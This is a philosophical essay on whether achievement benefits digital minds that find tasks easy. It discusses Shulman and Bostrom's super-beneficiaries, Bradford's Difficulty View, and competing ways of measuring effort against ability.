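# Achievement as a welfare good for minds to whom tasks come easily

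## The claim that digital minds could be super-achievers, and the objection from ease

Many philosophers believe that achieving things is good for the person who achieves them, apart from any pleasure, money or praise that follows. Some add that an achievement has this value because it is difficult, so finishing a marathon benefits a person more than walking to the corner shop. If they are right, a digital mind that could prove a major theorem with hardly any trouble might gain very little from proving it. This possibility bears on an argument that Shulman and Bostrom make in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). They argue that digital minds could one day draw far more welfare than humans can from the same resources, and achievement is among the goods they expect such minds to have in abundance.

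### Welfare, and why achievement is part of it

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. This is narrower than goodness in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting. Theories of welfare usually fall into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective list theorists hold that several things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person, and not only because she enjoys or wants them.

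Much of the case against hedonism rests on Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its user the perfect illusion of, say, writing a great novel. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because we want to do things, not just to have the experience of doing them. A desire theorist can agree, since the user wanted to write a novel and never did, so the thought experiment does not by itself establish an objective list theory. But it does suggest that actually achieving something might matter to a life, beyond the feeling of having achieved it.

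Dietz (2023) points out in *Too Easy, Too Good, Too Late?* that for hedonists and desire theorists, an achievement benefits someone only so far as it brings her pleasure or satisfies a desire. Most objective list theorists count achievement as a good in its own right. Dietz supports this view with the example of a scientist whose years of dedicated work lead to a cure for a rare disease. Her life seems better for her than if she had spent her days watching television, or had done the same work and failed to find the cure, even if she would have been equally cheerful in each case. Portmore (2007), in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, reports that many philosophers think achieving one's goals can add to one's welfare apart from anything that the objects of those goals contribute.

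The scientist's cure is useful, which makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit to her comes from achieving and how much from the cure. Dunkle (2019), in *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, separates the two with the example of an artist who creates a beautiful and original work and immediately loses it in a studio fire. Dunkle judges that creating it still made her life go better, even though the product (whatever an activity results in, here a painting) is gone. Philosophers call this gain achievement-value, meaning what an achievement adds to the achiever's welfare apart from the worth of its product. Dietz reports that the philosopher Gwen Bradford goes further and argues that the product need not be worth anything. Standing on top of Mount Everest is not a valuable state of affairs, but climbing there is an achievement, and so is a daring and clever heist, even though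 its product is bad. Dietz accepts that such feats count for something, but thinks that achievements with valuable products are especially important to our well-being.

Not every success has achievement-value; Dunkle gives the example of going out to get the mail. An account of achievement has to explain why the burnt painting has this value when fetching the mail doesn't, and the natural answer is that painting something beautiful and original is hard. Thomas Hurka, a leading defender of objective goods, argues that extended and difficult achievements are more significant than narrow and easy ones, and *The Elements of Well-Being* endorses his argument.

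### Super-beneficiaries and super-achievers

A digital mind is a mind run on computer hardware, perhaps a simulation of a human brain or a descendant of today's machine-learning systems. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters about digital minds, which they defined as computer systems with a capacity for subjective experience. The median respondent thought it 90% likely that such minds are possible in principle, though Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who already find the subject important. Philosophers dispute whether anything can go well or badly for a computer system at all, and *Artificial Persons* (2026) continues that dispute for AI without sentience. The argument here assumes that the digital minds under discussion have a welfare.

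Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. They chose it to replace Nozick's "utility monster", which they found pejorative. They then ask how a digital mind might become a super-beneficiary on each of the main theories of welfare, and they discuss achievement under objective list theories.

Shulman and Bostrom observe that many of the goods on the usual lists can take extreme forms. A superintelligent machine could cultivate intellectual virtues beyond the human range. A digital mind could begin life with extensive moral knowledge and perfect motivation to act on it, whereas every human adult has done some wrong. Friendship might consist of elements such as loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, which designers could recombine to give digital minds more and deeper friendships that last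 much longer. For achievement, they borrow an account from Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas (2006), on which an achievement's value reflects how far it results from the exercise of practical reason, and the best achievements meet a challenging goal through a hierarchical plan that divides into ever more intricate sub-plans. By that standard, Shulman and Bostrom find it easy to conceive of digital "super-achievers" that pursue ever more elaborate projects without flagging motivation or drifting attention.

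That is the whole passage on achievement, and it is a small part of Shulman and Bostrom's case. They list nine paths to superhuman welfare, and objective list goods (taken together with flourishing) are only one. Two others concern numbers and cost. People can copy software quickly and cheaply, so digital minds could soon outnumber humans, and each may need much less income than a human to live at a given standard. Another path is subjective speed. On fast hardware, a digital mind might think at least thousands of times faster than a human, and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year. Two more concern pleasure. Engineers might design minds that spend a larger share of their lives in pleasant states, or minds capable of more intense pleasures than any human brain can produce. Another two concern preferences, which designers could make trivially easy to satisfy (Shulman and Bostrom's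 example is a preference that there exist at least fourteen stars) or, more problematically, superhumanly strong. The last path is mind scale, since it would be something of a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient at turning resources into welfare.

An objection that concerns achievement alone therefore does not affect eight of the paths. A hedonist can ignore it, but it should trouble an objective list theorist who thinks that achievement is a large part of a good life and was inclined to accept that digital minds would have more of it than we do.

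Like Shulman and Bostrom, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply the idea of achievement to machines. In *AI Wellbeing*, they discuss Voyager, a program built on GPT-4 to play Minecraft. When Voyager crafts a new item, it saves the instructions to a library and can later use them as a single basic action, so its abilities accumulate. They take this to suggest that Voyager, or systems like it, could come to have significant well-being if perfectionism is true, meaning that developing and exercising a being's characteristic capacities is good in itself. The example can also raise a doubt that they do not discuss, because every skill in the library makes the next diamond pickaxe easier to craft. If the value of crafting one lies in the difficulty, the growth of ability that a perfectionist would count as a gain also makes later successes less valuable.

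### The objection from ease

Generalised, the doubt becomes an argument against digital super-achievers:

1. Achievement-value depends on difficulty. The more difficult an achievement is, the more it adds to the achiever's welfare, and an easy success adds little or nothing.
2. How difficult a task is depends on how much effort it takes from the agent, relative to what that agent is able to do.
3. Vastly capable minds need little effort, relative to their abilities, for the things they do.
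4. So vastly capable minds gain little achievement-value from the things they do.

Shulman and Bostrom do not consider this argument, and its first two premises come from philosophers who were not writing about digital minds, so the application here is a reconstruction.

Dunkle calls the idea behind premise 1 the Difficulty View, on which achieving a goal is valuable for the agent if it is difficult, and more valuable the more difficult it is. Bradford (2012), in *The Value of Achievements*, defends a version of this view, arguing that difficulty requires exercising the will. But as Dunkle admits, most philosophers find some of the view's implications hard to accept, and they add other conditions or replace difficulty altogether.

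Premise 2 captures the ordinary thought that a suitcase can be heavy for a child and light for a weightlifter, but it is less clear than it looks. Writers on achievement often discuss the amount of effort someone invests. Von Kriegstein (2017) complains in *Effort and Achievement* that they mean substantially different things by "effort" and so talk past each other.

Shulman and Bostrom's own description of digital minds supports premise 3. Much of human effort goes into returning to work after it has become dull or one's attention has wandered. A mind whose motivation never flags has no need to do this, so the trait that is supposed to make it a super-achiever also removes one of the main occasions for effort.

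The argument has a close precedent in the philosophy of religion. Pittard (2021), in *Worship and the Problem of Divine Achievement*, starts from Bradford's claim that something is an achievement only if the person who does it finds it difficult. He adds that a being must achieve something to deserve the kind of praise we give people for things that are to their credit. Classical theism arguably entails that nothing God does is difficult for God, so worshippers would seem to be wrong to praise God in this way. A digital mind is in the same position with every task it finds effortless, but its powers are finite, unlike God's, so there will always be something it finds hard.

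The objection from ease is different from the worry about ease that Dietz discusses. He imagines that the gods finally let Sisyphus leave his boulder at the summit, where it will go into a marvellous temple, but also send Heracles to help. Heracles could easily push the boulder up himself, so Sisyphus's efforts make no difference. Dietz fears that machines able to do all our work would leave humans in the same position, with little left to achieve. The objection from ease is about Heracles. He gets the boulder to the summit and the temple is better for it, but if achievement-value depends on effort relative to ability, he may gain almost nothing from doing so.

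Some readers will feel that this is unfair to Heracles, and the case of a highly practised violinist who performs a technical composition with relative ease supports them. On the Difficulty View, taken at face value, her performance has no significant value for her as an achievement, and a student who barely managed the same piece would have gained more from it. Dunkle regards this as a serious problem for the view unless difficulty is interpreted differently. Anyone who agrees has a reason to doubt premise 1 or premise 2 that doesn't depend on digital minds.

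The obvious reply is to give the capable mind harder goals. A task that would occupy a human mathematician for four years may take a digital mind a few minutes, but the digital mind can then move on to harder tasks. Shulman and Bostrom more or less include this reply already, since their super-achievers pursue ever more elaborate projects and the account they borrow requires the goals to be challenging. Someone who gives this reply accepts premises 1 and 2 but disputes premise 3, which has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading is that a vastly capable mind finds most *human* tasks easy, which is nearly true by definition. The conclusion follows only from the much stronger reading, that such a mind finds everything it attempts easy.

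Whether the reply works depends on premise 3, and first on whether anything that happens in a computer amounts to effort. If nothing does, harder goals will not help, because the mind would never try hard, whether it succeeded or failed. Premise 1 depends on the explanation of why difficulty should be valuable, and it has rivals, among them Hurka and Tasioulas's view that the complexity of the plan is what matters. Premise 2 depends on how effort is measured. One could measure the total amount the agent spends, the share of its resources that this represents, or, following Dunkle, how much effort the same task would demand of others. On Dunkle's measure, a mind might do something very difficult without strain.

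### Three questions about how much a digital mind gains

If the objection from ease succeeds, it shows that each thing a digital mind achieves is worth little to it. It leaves open how much value the mind gets from its achievements over its whole life, and how much it gets per unit of resources. The value per unit of resources determines whether the mind is a super-beneficiary in Shulman and Bostrom's sense.

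The answers can differ, as in this invented example. Suppose a human has ten major achievements in her life, each worth 100 units of welfare to her, and uses 1,000 units of resources over her lifetime. Her total is 1,000 units of welfare, or one per unit of resources. A digital mind finds everything easy and gets one unit of welfare from each achievement, but it completes 500 of them and uses only 50 units of resources. It gets far less welfare than she does per achievement and half as much in total (500 units), but ten times as much per unit of resources.

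Discussions of digital minds often conflate these questions. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related objection to Shulman and Bostrom, who define a super-beneficiary by how efficiently an individual derives well-being from resources but then offer rapid reproduction as a path to becoming one. A large population raises the total welfare of digital minds without making any one of them more efficient. The post also asks whether a mind that maximised one good would end up with very little of the others, which matters for the value of its life as a whole, however great each of its achievements.

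The meaning of "super-beneficiary" has also shifted. Caviola and Saad use it for an entity whose individual capacity for welfare vastly exceeds a human's, and their definition doesn't include efficiency. They asked respondents about digital minds with more than 1,000 times the human capacity for welfare. The median answer was that such minds would account for 7.5% of all digital welfare ten years after the first digital mind, and the most common answer was zero. One reason respondents gave was that welfare may not grow in proportion to cognitive power. If the objection from ease is sound, achievement is one good for which greater power could reduce the benefit of each success.

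The invented numbers also depend on the assumption that small amounts of achievement-value add up, which a defender of the objection may reject. Someone who thinks that successes below a certain level of difficulty have no achievement-value would put the digital mind's total at zero, however many tasks it completed and however cheap it was to run.

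## Why difficulty might make an achievement valuable

Whether a very easy success is worth a little to the one who has it, or nothing at all, depends on why difficulty would matter. Difficulty is an odd thing to value, since people often try to avoid it. Gwen Bradford has worked out the fullest answer, first in *The Value of Achievements* and then in her 2015 book *Achievement*, where she considers what an achievement is and then why it is good. The applications to digital minds are again extrapolations.

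### A difficult process that competently causes its product

On Bradford's account, every achievement is a process that ends in a product. The product can be a separate thing, for example a novel, or the activity itself, as when someone plays a piece of music. But many processes end in products without anyone achieving anything, such as an acorn growing into an oak, so Bradford adds two conditions.

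One condition for an achievement is that the process must be difficult for whoever carries it out. Tying shoelaces is no achievement for Bradford, but it is for Jim, who has only one arm. Learning to drive is an achievement, but routine driving afterwards isn't.

The other condition is that the agent must competently cause the product. In *Failure*, a later paper, Bradford imagines a man called Charlie who has never played golf. He swings wildly, facing the wrong way, and a bird catches the ball and drops it in the hole. However hard Charlie tried, he hasn't achieved a hole-in-one. Von Kriegstein's *Review of Gwen Bradford* (2016) explains competence as, roughly, having enough justified true beliefs about how one's actions bring about the product. Tying shoelaces takes few such beliefs, while building robots takes many. The condition allows for luck, since a runner who narrowly beats very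 skilled competitors has still achieved something.

A digital mind that proves a theorem and understands its own proof would be as competent as any human mathematician. If its proof isn't an achievement, that must be because the proof was easy for it.

### The case against counting only the product

A simpler theory would do without difficulty. On what Bradford calls the Simple Product view, an achievement is worth exactly what its product is worth: a cure for cancer is a great good, so finding one is a great achievement. Bradford turns her Everest example against this view. If being at the top were all that mattered, climbing there would be a waste of effort when one could go by helicopter, yet nobody thinks the passenger has achieved what the climber has. (The pilot is another matter. Bradford notes that the flight is extraordinarily hard, and that when she wrote only one person had done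 it, in 2005.)

A defender of the Simple Product view can answer that the climb is itself a valuable product. Bradford's response, as Hirji (2018) describes it in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, is that the defender will explain the climb's value by the tenacity, strength or courage it displays, and so will appeal to difficulty again. This response works for tenacity, but the defender could also cite skill, and people can display great skill in things they find easy. So the Everest case shows that the process matters, but it doesn't settle whether difficulty is what matters about the process.

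Bradford's other main argument tries to isolate difficulty. She describes two novelists, Smith and Jones. Smith has the usual troubles, such as writer's block, months of unusable work, and an editor pressing him to finish. Jones has similar troubles, but his house also burns down with part of the novel in it, his dog dies, his wife leaves him, and he suffers from depression that can make an ordinary day agonising. The two novels turn out equally good, but Bradford thinks Jones's achievement is better. Since the products are equal, the extra value must come from the process, and Jones's process differs from Smith's in being harder.

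Many readers share her judgement about Jones, but Hassan (2015), in *Gwen Bradford, Achievement*, points out that the example mixes two types of difficulty. Some obstacles are intrinsic to writing a good novel, while a house fire is extrinsic because overcoming it is not part of writing well. Extrinsic difficulty often seems to add nothing to an achievement. Tennis is harder on a rundown court with bad racquets, but the players don't earn more admiration for it. Weightlifters add weight to the bar, but they don't numb their fingers, and it is not obvious that they would achieve more if they did.

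This distinction matters for a digital mind because its designers could make any theorem hard for it, for example by damaging its memory or flooding it with distractions. If extrinsic difficulty counts in full towards an achievement's value, doing this would benefit the mind in at least one respect. If that is hard to believe, we have reason to suspect that Jones impresses us for a different reason, perhaps because of the character he shows.

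Bradford accepts that, on her theory, washing all one's clothes in a basin with a washboard is an achievement. One might object that surely nobody has a reason to start doing laundry that way. Bradford replies that people do much the same when they bake bread or brew beer at home, although they could easily get better bread and beer elsewhere. They do these things in their leisure time, for no further purpose, which suggests that they find difficult activity worthwhile in itself. Most of us should still use the washing machine, because we have more valuable achievements to pursue and more pressing obligations to meet.

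*The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (2017), a post on John Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions, gives a harsher case. A cancer researcher insists on ignoring all earlier findings, and so discovers a cure several years later than he could have. Bradford can again reply that his achievement is more valuable for being harder, but that the harm to patients who had to wait matters far more.

### The will, reason and their unity

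Bradford uses perfectionism to explain why difficulty is good. An objective list theorist can put achievement on the list, but that doesn't explain why it belongs there. A perfectionist can say that knowledge, friendship and achievement are all good for the same reason, because each involves exercising capacities characteristic of human beings. Perfectionists since Aristotle have counted reason among these capacities, and Bradford adds the will, which includes the ability to exert effort. As von Kriegstein describes Bradford's test, a capacity qualifies if almost everyone exercises it, almost inevitably, in the course of a human life, and if exercising it seems worthwhile.

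Doing something difficult takes a lot of effort, so it exercises the will to a high degree. Doing it competently also exercises reason. Bradford argues that both are good, and that because the agent exercises them in a single process with a single product, an achievement is an organic unity, a whole worth more than the sum of its parts. A useful product makes the achievement more valuable. But not all achievements have one, so the product's worth is not part of what she calls their *essential* value.

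Suppose, for illustration, that in a hard-won proof the exercise of the will is worth ten units, the exercise of reason ten, and their unity another five. The human mathematician gains all 25. A digital mind that finds the proof without effort gains only the ten for reason. Bradford wouldn't call the proof an achievement for this mind, and strictly speaking it has no achievement-value. But if perfectionism is true, the ten units still benefit the mind, and one that reasons superbly all day would gain such benefits constantly.

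In *Failure*, a later work, Bradford argues that the function of practical reason is to attain ends, and that fulfilling this function is good in addition to the reasoning itself. She counts peeling a banana or making a sandwich as a success, because one attains an end, but not as an achievement, because it takes too little effort. If every attained end fulfils practical reason, even trivial successes should do some good, and a digital mind could have an enormous number of them. Even if the objection from ease is right about achievement, the mind would then still have a good that closely resembles it.

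Von Kriegstein suspects that many people who agree that the will is a central human capacity are thinking of something like Kant's good will, and would expect people to exercise it excellently by choosing as morality requires. Bradford means something closer to Nietzsche's will to power, which expresses itself in overcoming resistance. The difference matters a great deal here because Shulman and Bostrom's digital mind, which is perfectly motivated to do right, would have an excellent will in Kant's sense without ever straining.

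The second doubt is about whose capacities count, since Bradford's test picks out what is nearly universal in *human* life. If digital minds hardly ever had to exert themselves, the will might not be one of their characteristic capacities. A perfectionist would then have no reason to think that difficult activity is good for them, or that they miss anything by finding their work easy. Their good would lie in whatever else they characteristically do.

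### From effort to difficulty

For Bradford, how difficult something is depends entirely on how much effort it takes from the agent. Complexity makes a task difficult only so far as it makes the task require effort. A conversation in one's native language is easy despite being complex, and even a task as simple as holding a heavy rock overhead for a couple of minutes can be hard. On this view, the elaborateness of the projects that Shulman and Bostrom's super-achievers pursue adds nothing to their difficulty if these digital minds can carry them out without strain.

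Gwen Bradford treats effort as primitive, meaning she doesn't analyse it into anything more basic. Her examples, which von Kriegstein quotes in *Effort and Achievement*, include getting out of a cosy bed, lifting heavy groceries out of the car and resisting the temptation to lose focus in a boring lecture. In his review, von Kriegstein complains that she sometimes writes as if effort always meant overcoming an inner resistance, which leaves it unclear what to say about people in a state of flow, who are too absorbed in a demanding activity to need to force themselves. A digital mind whose attention never drifts would be in something like permanent flow. If effort requires inner resistance, such a mind exerts none, however hard the problem, but otherwise it may be exerting a great deal.

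To compare the difficulty of tasks, Bradford proposes a unit of effort called the eff-minute, which combines the intensity of an effort with how long it lasts. The obvious rule would be that the task with more eff-minutes is more difficult. Suppose one person works for an hour at an intensity of nine, for a total of 540 eff-minutes, and another spends 1,000 hours on an undemanding task at an intensity of one, for a total of 60,000. By this rule, the second task is more than a hundred times as difficult as the first.

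Bradford thinks it can't be right that a long, undemanding task scores higher than an hour of hard work. She compares this to the repugnant conclusion in population ethics, that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. She proposes counting only effort above a threshold of intensity. If the threshold is five, the undemanding task scores zero, and the hour of hard work still scores in the hundreds.

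On Bradford's account, very easy successes do not add up, however many a digital mind has. Intense effort does, but measuring it raises a question that doesn't arise for humans, which is whether to count minutes of subjective time (time as the mind lives through it) or of clock time. Suppose a digital mind runs a thousand times faster than a human brain and struggles with a problem, at an intensity of nine, for 1,000 subjective minutes. Only one minute passes on the clock, so the struggle comes to 9,000 eff-minutes in subjective time but nine in clock time. Clock time gives an absurd result, because moving the same mind to slower hardware would make the same struggle a greater achievement. Subjective time is surely the better measure, and by that measure a fast mind that does find something hard could build up difficulty very quickly.

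Bradford needs a second threshold, for how difficult an activity must be to count as difficult outright, and therefore as an achievement. She lets it vary with the kind of activity. Marathons demand more intense effort than board games, so their threshold is higher. Von Kriegstein finds this strange, because any activity belongs to many kinds. A digital mind's proof might take enough effort to count as difficult for a calculation, but not for research mathematics. Whether the mind has achieved something would then depend on how somebody chose to classify the proof, and it is hard to see how the mind's welfare could depend on that.

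### The virtuoso and the beginner

Bradford's theory has its most surprising consequences for highly skilled people. Like Dunkle, she considers a violinist who plays with ease. Hers is a virtuoso who performs a Paganini caprice flawlessly. Hirji reports that Bradford counts the performance as an achievement relative to outstandingly talented violinists, because even they find the caprice difficult. But the virtuoso doesn't find it difficult, so the performance isn't an achievement for him. Because he exerts no great effort, he misses the good of exercising the will.

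Bradford thinks this verdict seems wrong because, when we call the performance a great achievement, we are comparing it with what other violinists can do. Once we consider how easy it was for him, she thinks, the impression fades. Von Kriegstein gives a similar explanation of why college students admire classmates who do well without working. Success with little effort usually indicates high ability, and he thinks the students are admiring that ability.

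Danaher's experience as a student suggests that difficulty may not explain the value of every achievement. He solved maths problems by brute force, while a friend found short and elegant solutions. He always regarded the friend's solutions as the greater mathematical achievements, although his own took more work. He suggests that finding an elegant solution may be the harder task. But it might not have been harder for his friend. Hirji goes further and argues that effortlessness can be part of what makes a performance an achievement. Dunkle keeps the link with difficulty but measures it by how much effort the performance would take other people.

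If Bradford is right about the virtuoso, then proving a major theorem would not be a great achievement for a digital mind that did it without strain. Human mathematicians could still call the proof a great achievement, meaning that it would have been one for any of them.

Hirji suggests on Bradford's behalf that the violinist's years of practice were a difficult process that produced his skill, so acquiring the skill was itself an achievement. A digital mind may lack even this achievement. If engineers copy a mind that already has the skill, the new copy has never practised anything. The original may have acquired its abilities through a training process in which it made no effort of its own.

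Beginners do much better on this theory. Since only effort counts towards difficulty, a third-grader who solves a simple equation may achieve as much as a brilliant mathematician who discovers a new proof, if they try equally hard. Hirji calls this "remarkably egalitarian", because natural talent gives nobody an advantage. The drawback, according to von Kriegstein, is that Bradford has to say that winning Olympic gold was no more of an achievement for Michael Phelps than swimming a mile within an hour was for a third-grader. It seems equally true that Phelps has simply achieved more than any third-grader.

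On this egalitarian view, superhuman ability neither makes a digital mind a super-achiever nor prevents it from achieving as much as anyone else. A digital mind that found a problem as hard as the third-grader finds her equation, and solved it with as much effort, would gain as much as she does. To gain more than any human from a single achievement, it would need to be capable of more effort, not just better results. Bradford thinks some humans can try harder than others. Von Kriegstein replies that "effort" can also mean the share of one's resources that one uses, and in that sense nobody's maximum is higher than anyone else's.

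### Keller and Portmore on effort and welfare

Bradford mainly asks what makes achievements valuable, and according to Hirji she treats their contribution to the achiever's well-being as a separate question. Simon Keller (2004) writes about welfare directly. He holds that achieving one's goals makes one better off in itself, even if the goals are irrational or not worth pursuing. How much better off depends on the amount of productive effort, meaning effort that helps bring the goal about. On his view, a runner with one leg gains more from finishing a marathon than a runner with two, because finishing takes her more productive effort.

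Keller's principle has no threshold. Portmore points out that it makes every achieved goal at least slightly beneficial, because nobody achieves a goal without some productive effort. A digital mind would therefore gain something from each easy success, and enough of these successes could add up to a very large benefit. The total also depends on how fast the benefit grows with effort, which the principle leaves open beyond holding that more effort brings more benefit.

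Keller's view is ambiguous in a way that could further help the capable mind. In another of his examples, one athlete wins gold and another wins silver, and he says that the gold medallist contributes more productive effort. If a better result makes the same exertion count as more productive, a mind that gets spectacular results from very little work might gain a great deal from them. But if "productive" only excludes effort that achieved nothing, ease remains a disadvantage. As Portmore notes, Keller accepts that a life goes best in this respect if one chooses goals that one will achieve and that take as much effort as possible.

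Portmore thinks this is wrong, because a task can take more effort without being more difficult. He imagines having a set of very simple sums to do, which he could either work out with pencil and paper or do with a calculator he would have to buy. Doing them by hand would take more effort, but it would be more tedious rather than more difficult. Likewise, counting two jars of marbles with a push-button counter takes twice the effort of counting one jar but is no harder. Portmore counts a goal as difficult only if achieving it requires great skill, talent, strength, stamina or ingenuity. Keller's principle implies that, other things being equal, Portmore would be better off doing the sums by hand, which Portmore finds very hard to accept.

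These examples aren't a problem for Bradford, because neither sums nor marbles demand the intense effort her threshold requires. The threshold doesn't help her with another of Portmore's cases, which he takes from Hurka. Mozart, on some accounts, composed effortlessly, and Portmore holds that the symphonies are no less of an achievement for that, since they were very difficult to write by absolute standards.

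A theorem that takes great ingenuity is difficult by the same standards, even for a digital mind that has more than enough ingenuity. Someone who measures difficulty this way will reject the second premise of the objection from ease, that difficulty depends on effort relative to ability. But Portmore's distinction also implies that a digital mind might expend a lot of effort without doing anything difficult, for example by checking a billion simple cases one after another.

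Portmore agrees with Keller that people gain more from achieving a goal when they have invested more in it, and he measures that investment by what they have sacrificed. In his example, Fred and Greg train equally hard for the Olympics. Fred would rather train than do anything else, while Greg dislikes training and misses his family. Portmore judges that Greg has more to gain from a medal because winning would redeem his sacrifices.

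A digital mind with unflagging motivation is in Fred's position because it gives up nothing it would prefer, and so has no sacrifices to redeem. But Portmore also holds that redeeming a sacrifice never does more than make up for it, so Greg, even with his medal, is no better off in this respect than if he had had nothing to sacrifice. A mind that enjoys all its work would miss the benefit of redeeming a sacrifice, but it would also avoid a loss at least as large.

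## Measuring effort against ability

In Portmore's example, Fred and Greg train equally hard for the Olympics. That could mean they use the same amount of energy, or the same share of the energy each has. The difference hardly matters for two athletes of similar fitness, but it matters a great deal when one agent is a digital mind with far more energy than any human. The second premise of the objection from ease is that difficulty depends on effort relative to ability, but it doesn't specify whether to compare amounts or shares.

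### Amounts and shares

In *Effort and Achievement*, von Kriegstein treats effort as the use of limited resources that are internal to the agent. They may be physical, like a lumberjack's, or mental, like a philosopher's. Money is not internal in this sense. Neither is blood, because a donor can't direct her blood at will as she directs her limbs and thoughts. He then distinguishes two measures. Absolute effort is the total amount of these resources that an agent spends on a task:

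absolute effort = average intensity × duration

Percentage effort is the share of her available resources that she spends:

percentage effort = absolute effort ÷ the most absolute effort she could have spent between adopting the goal and the last moment when she could still reach it

A student who works for ten hours at an intensity of six puts in 60 units of absolute effort. If she could have managed 120 units before her deadline, her percentage effort is 50%.

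He illustrates the difference with two political donors. Donald Trump gives 31 million dollars to help one candidate, which is 1% of his wealth, and the fictional Ronald Chump gives 2,500 dollars to help the other, which is half of his. Trump makes the greater financial effort in absolute terms, and Chump makes the greater effort relative to his wealth. The example separates the two notions, but it is a poor guide to which of them matters for achievement. Chump has only 2,500 dollars left to live on, so he may impress us because of what he has sacrificed. A mathematician who thinks as hard as she can all day usually makes no similar sacrifice, because she can do it again after a night's sleep.

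Michael Phelps and the third-grader are a better example. Swimming 1,000 metres is more of an achievement for her than for him, seemingly because it takes her more effort. She clearly gets much closer to her limit than Phelps does but, as von Kriegstein points out, it isn't clear that she spends more physical and mental resources. He concludes that percentage effort explains how the same feat can be more of an achievement for one person than for another.

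### Three minds

The numbers in this example are invented, and neither von Kriegstein nor Bradford applies these measures to digital minds. A human has 1,000 units of effort available and uses 600 of them to prove a theorem. A *skilled* digital mind also has 1,000 units, but it is so good at mathematics that it needs only 6 for the proof. A *large* digital mind has 100,000 units but is no better at mathematics than the human, so it also needs 600.

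| | Units available | Units spent on the theorem | Percentage effort on the theorem | Units spent on a task that takes 60% of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 600 |
| Skilled mind | 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% | 600 |
| Large mind | 100,000 | 600 | 0.6% | 60,000 |

On the percentage measure, both digital minds score a hundredth as high as the human, so the objection from ease applies to both. On the absolute measure, it applies only to the skilled mind, because the large mind exerted exactly as much effort as the human. If absolute effort is what makes something difficult, the theorem was as difficult for the large mind as for the human, and proving it was as much of an achievement.

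"Ability" therefore covers both skill and the size of an agent's reserves. Greater skill reduces both the amount of effort a task takes and the percentage of the agent's reserves it uses, while greater reserves reduce only the percentage.

The last column of the table gives each of them a task that takes 60% of its capacity. By the percentage measure, all three have now made the same effort. By the absolute measure, the large mind has made 100 times as much effort as the human. If achievement-value grew in proportion to effort, it would gain 100 times as much from a single success. So the absolute measure leaves room for digital super-achievers, at least among minds with large reserves. On the percentage measure nobody can score above 100%, and a human who gives everything she has is already there. (How much a mind gains over its whole life also depends on how many successes it has.)

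If von Kriegstein is right, such successes would not count for less just because the mind had one every day. He rejects the idea that an achievement has to stand out in the agent's life, because it would imply that the best way to fill a life with great achievements is to be unambitious most of the time and do something impressive every so often. He grants that people who regularly reach impressive goals may stop thinking of their successes as great achievements, but holds that this doesn't make the successes any smaller.

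The table assumes that a unit of effort is the same for a human as for a digital mind, but it is not obvious what would make this true. Von Kriegstein faces a smaller version of the problem with the lumberjack and the philosopher. He suggests converting physical into mental effort by comparing how much each contributes to achievement. That method doesn't help here, because how much a digital mind's effort contributes to its achievements is the question in dispute. Energy would be an odd common unit, since the same mind would then make more effort on a less efficient chip. The percentage measure avoids this difficulty because a share has no unit. Anyone who prefers the absolute measure needs to provide a way to convert between human and digital effort. Until someone does, "100 times as much effort" has a clear meaning only in an invented example.

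### Bradford's objections to the percentage measure

Bradford rejects the percentage measure. *Agents and Achievement*, a paper that responds to her book, describes her example of two women, Betty and Steph, who run the same distance at the same pace. Steph is at 80% of her maximum effort and Betty is at 60%. On the percentage measure, Steph's run is more difficult. Bradford replies that Betty's spare capacity "just isn't relevant" to how difficult her run is, and means only that she could do something more difficult.

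*Agents and Achievement* defends the percentage measure by changing the story. Betty now paces Steph through a whole race, and they finish together in 23 minutes and 30 seconds. The race takes all the effort Steph can make but only 85% of what Betty can, so surely Steph has done the more difficult thing.

Perhaps she has, but a defender of the absolute measure can agree. Betty is the better runner, so she may have needed less effort to keep up that pace, just as the skilled mind needed less effort to prove the theorem. To decide between the measures, we need a case where the amount of effort stays the same and only the capacity changes.

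Bradford gives a counterexample to measuring a task's difficulty by the percentage of a person's capacity for effort that it uses. While Betty is running, the Fairy Godmother of Abilities multiplies her capacity for effort by ten, then returns it to normal five minutes later. Betty notices nothing and runs as before. On the percentage measure, her run becomes far less difficult for those five minutes. This seems wrong, because nothing has changed in the run or in how she is running it.

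The spell would also affect her percentage effort over a whole race. Suppose Betty's goal is to finish within 50 minutes, and she just manages it by running at 90% of her normal maximum throughout. With the fairy's help, she could exert as much effort in the five enchanted minutes as in fifty ordinary ones, so the most she could exert over the race rises from 50 minutes' worth to 95. Her percentage effort therefore falls from 90% to about 47%.

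Von Kriegstein retells the story with Steph at the side of the track. Steph knows about the spell and yells at Betty to try harder, while Betty insists that she is working as hard as before. He thinks each is right in her own sense of "effort". In Steph's sense, everyone's maximum effort is always 100%, so the fairy can't have increased Betty's capacity for effort. The fairy can only have given her more resources, most of which Betty left unused. This shows that the percentage measure is coherent, but it doesn't make it more believable that Betty's five minutes were easier than the rest of her run.

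*Agents and Achievement* denies that the story could happen. Effort and the feeling of effort go together, so anyone who suddenly had a greater capacity to run would feel the difference. The paper appeals to VO2 max, the most oxygen a person's body can extract during vigorous exercise. VO2 max varies between athletes, but all of them find it hard to perform at their own maximum.

That may be true of human bodies. For a digital mind, engineers could do what the fairy does by assigning it ten times as much hardware without telling it. If the mind was in the middle of a proof and carried on as before, it is very hard to believe that the extra hardware, which it never used, made the proof less of an achievement.

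A defender of the percentage measure could respond by counting only the resources that an agent knows she could use. Betty's percentage effort would then stay at 90%. A drawback is that a mind could then achieve more by being ignorant of its own capacity, but this may be acceptable. If Betty knew that she had ten times her usual strength and still ran at her usual pace, we would naturally say that she was taking it easy.

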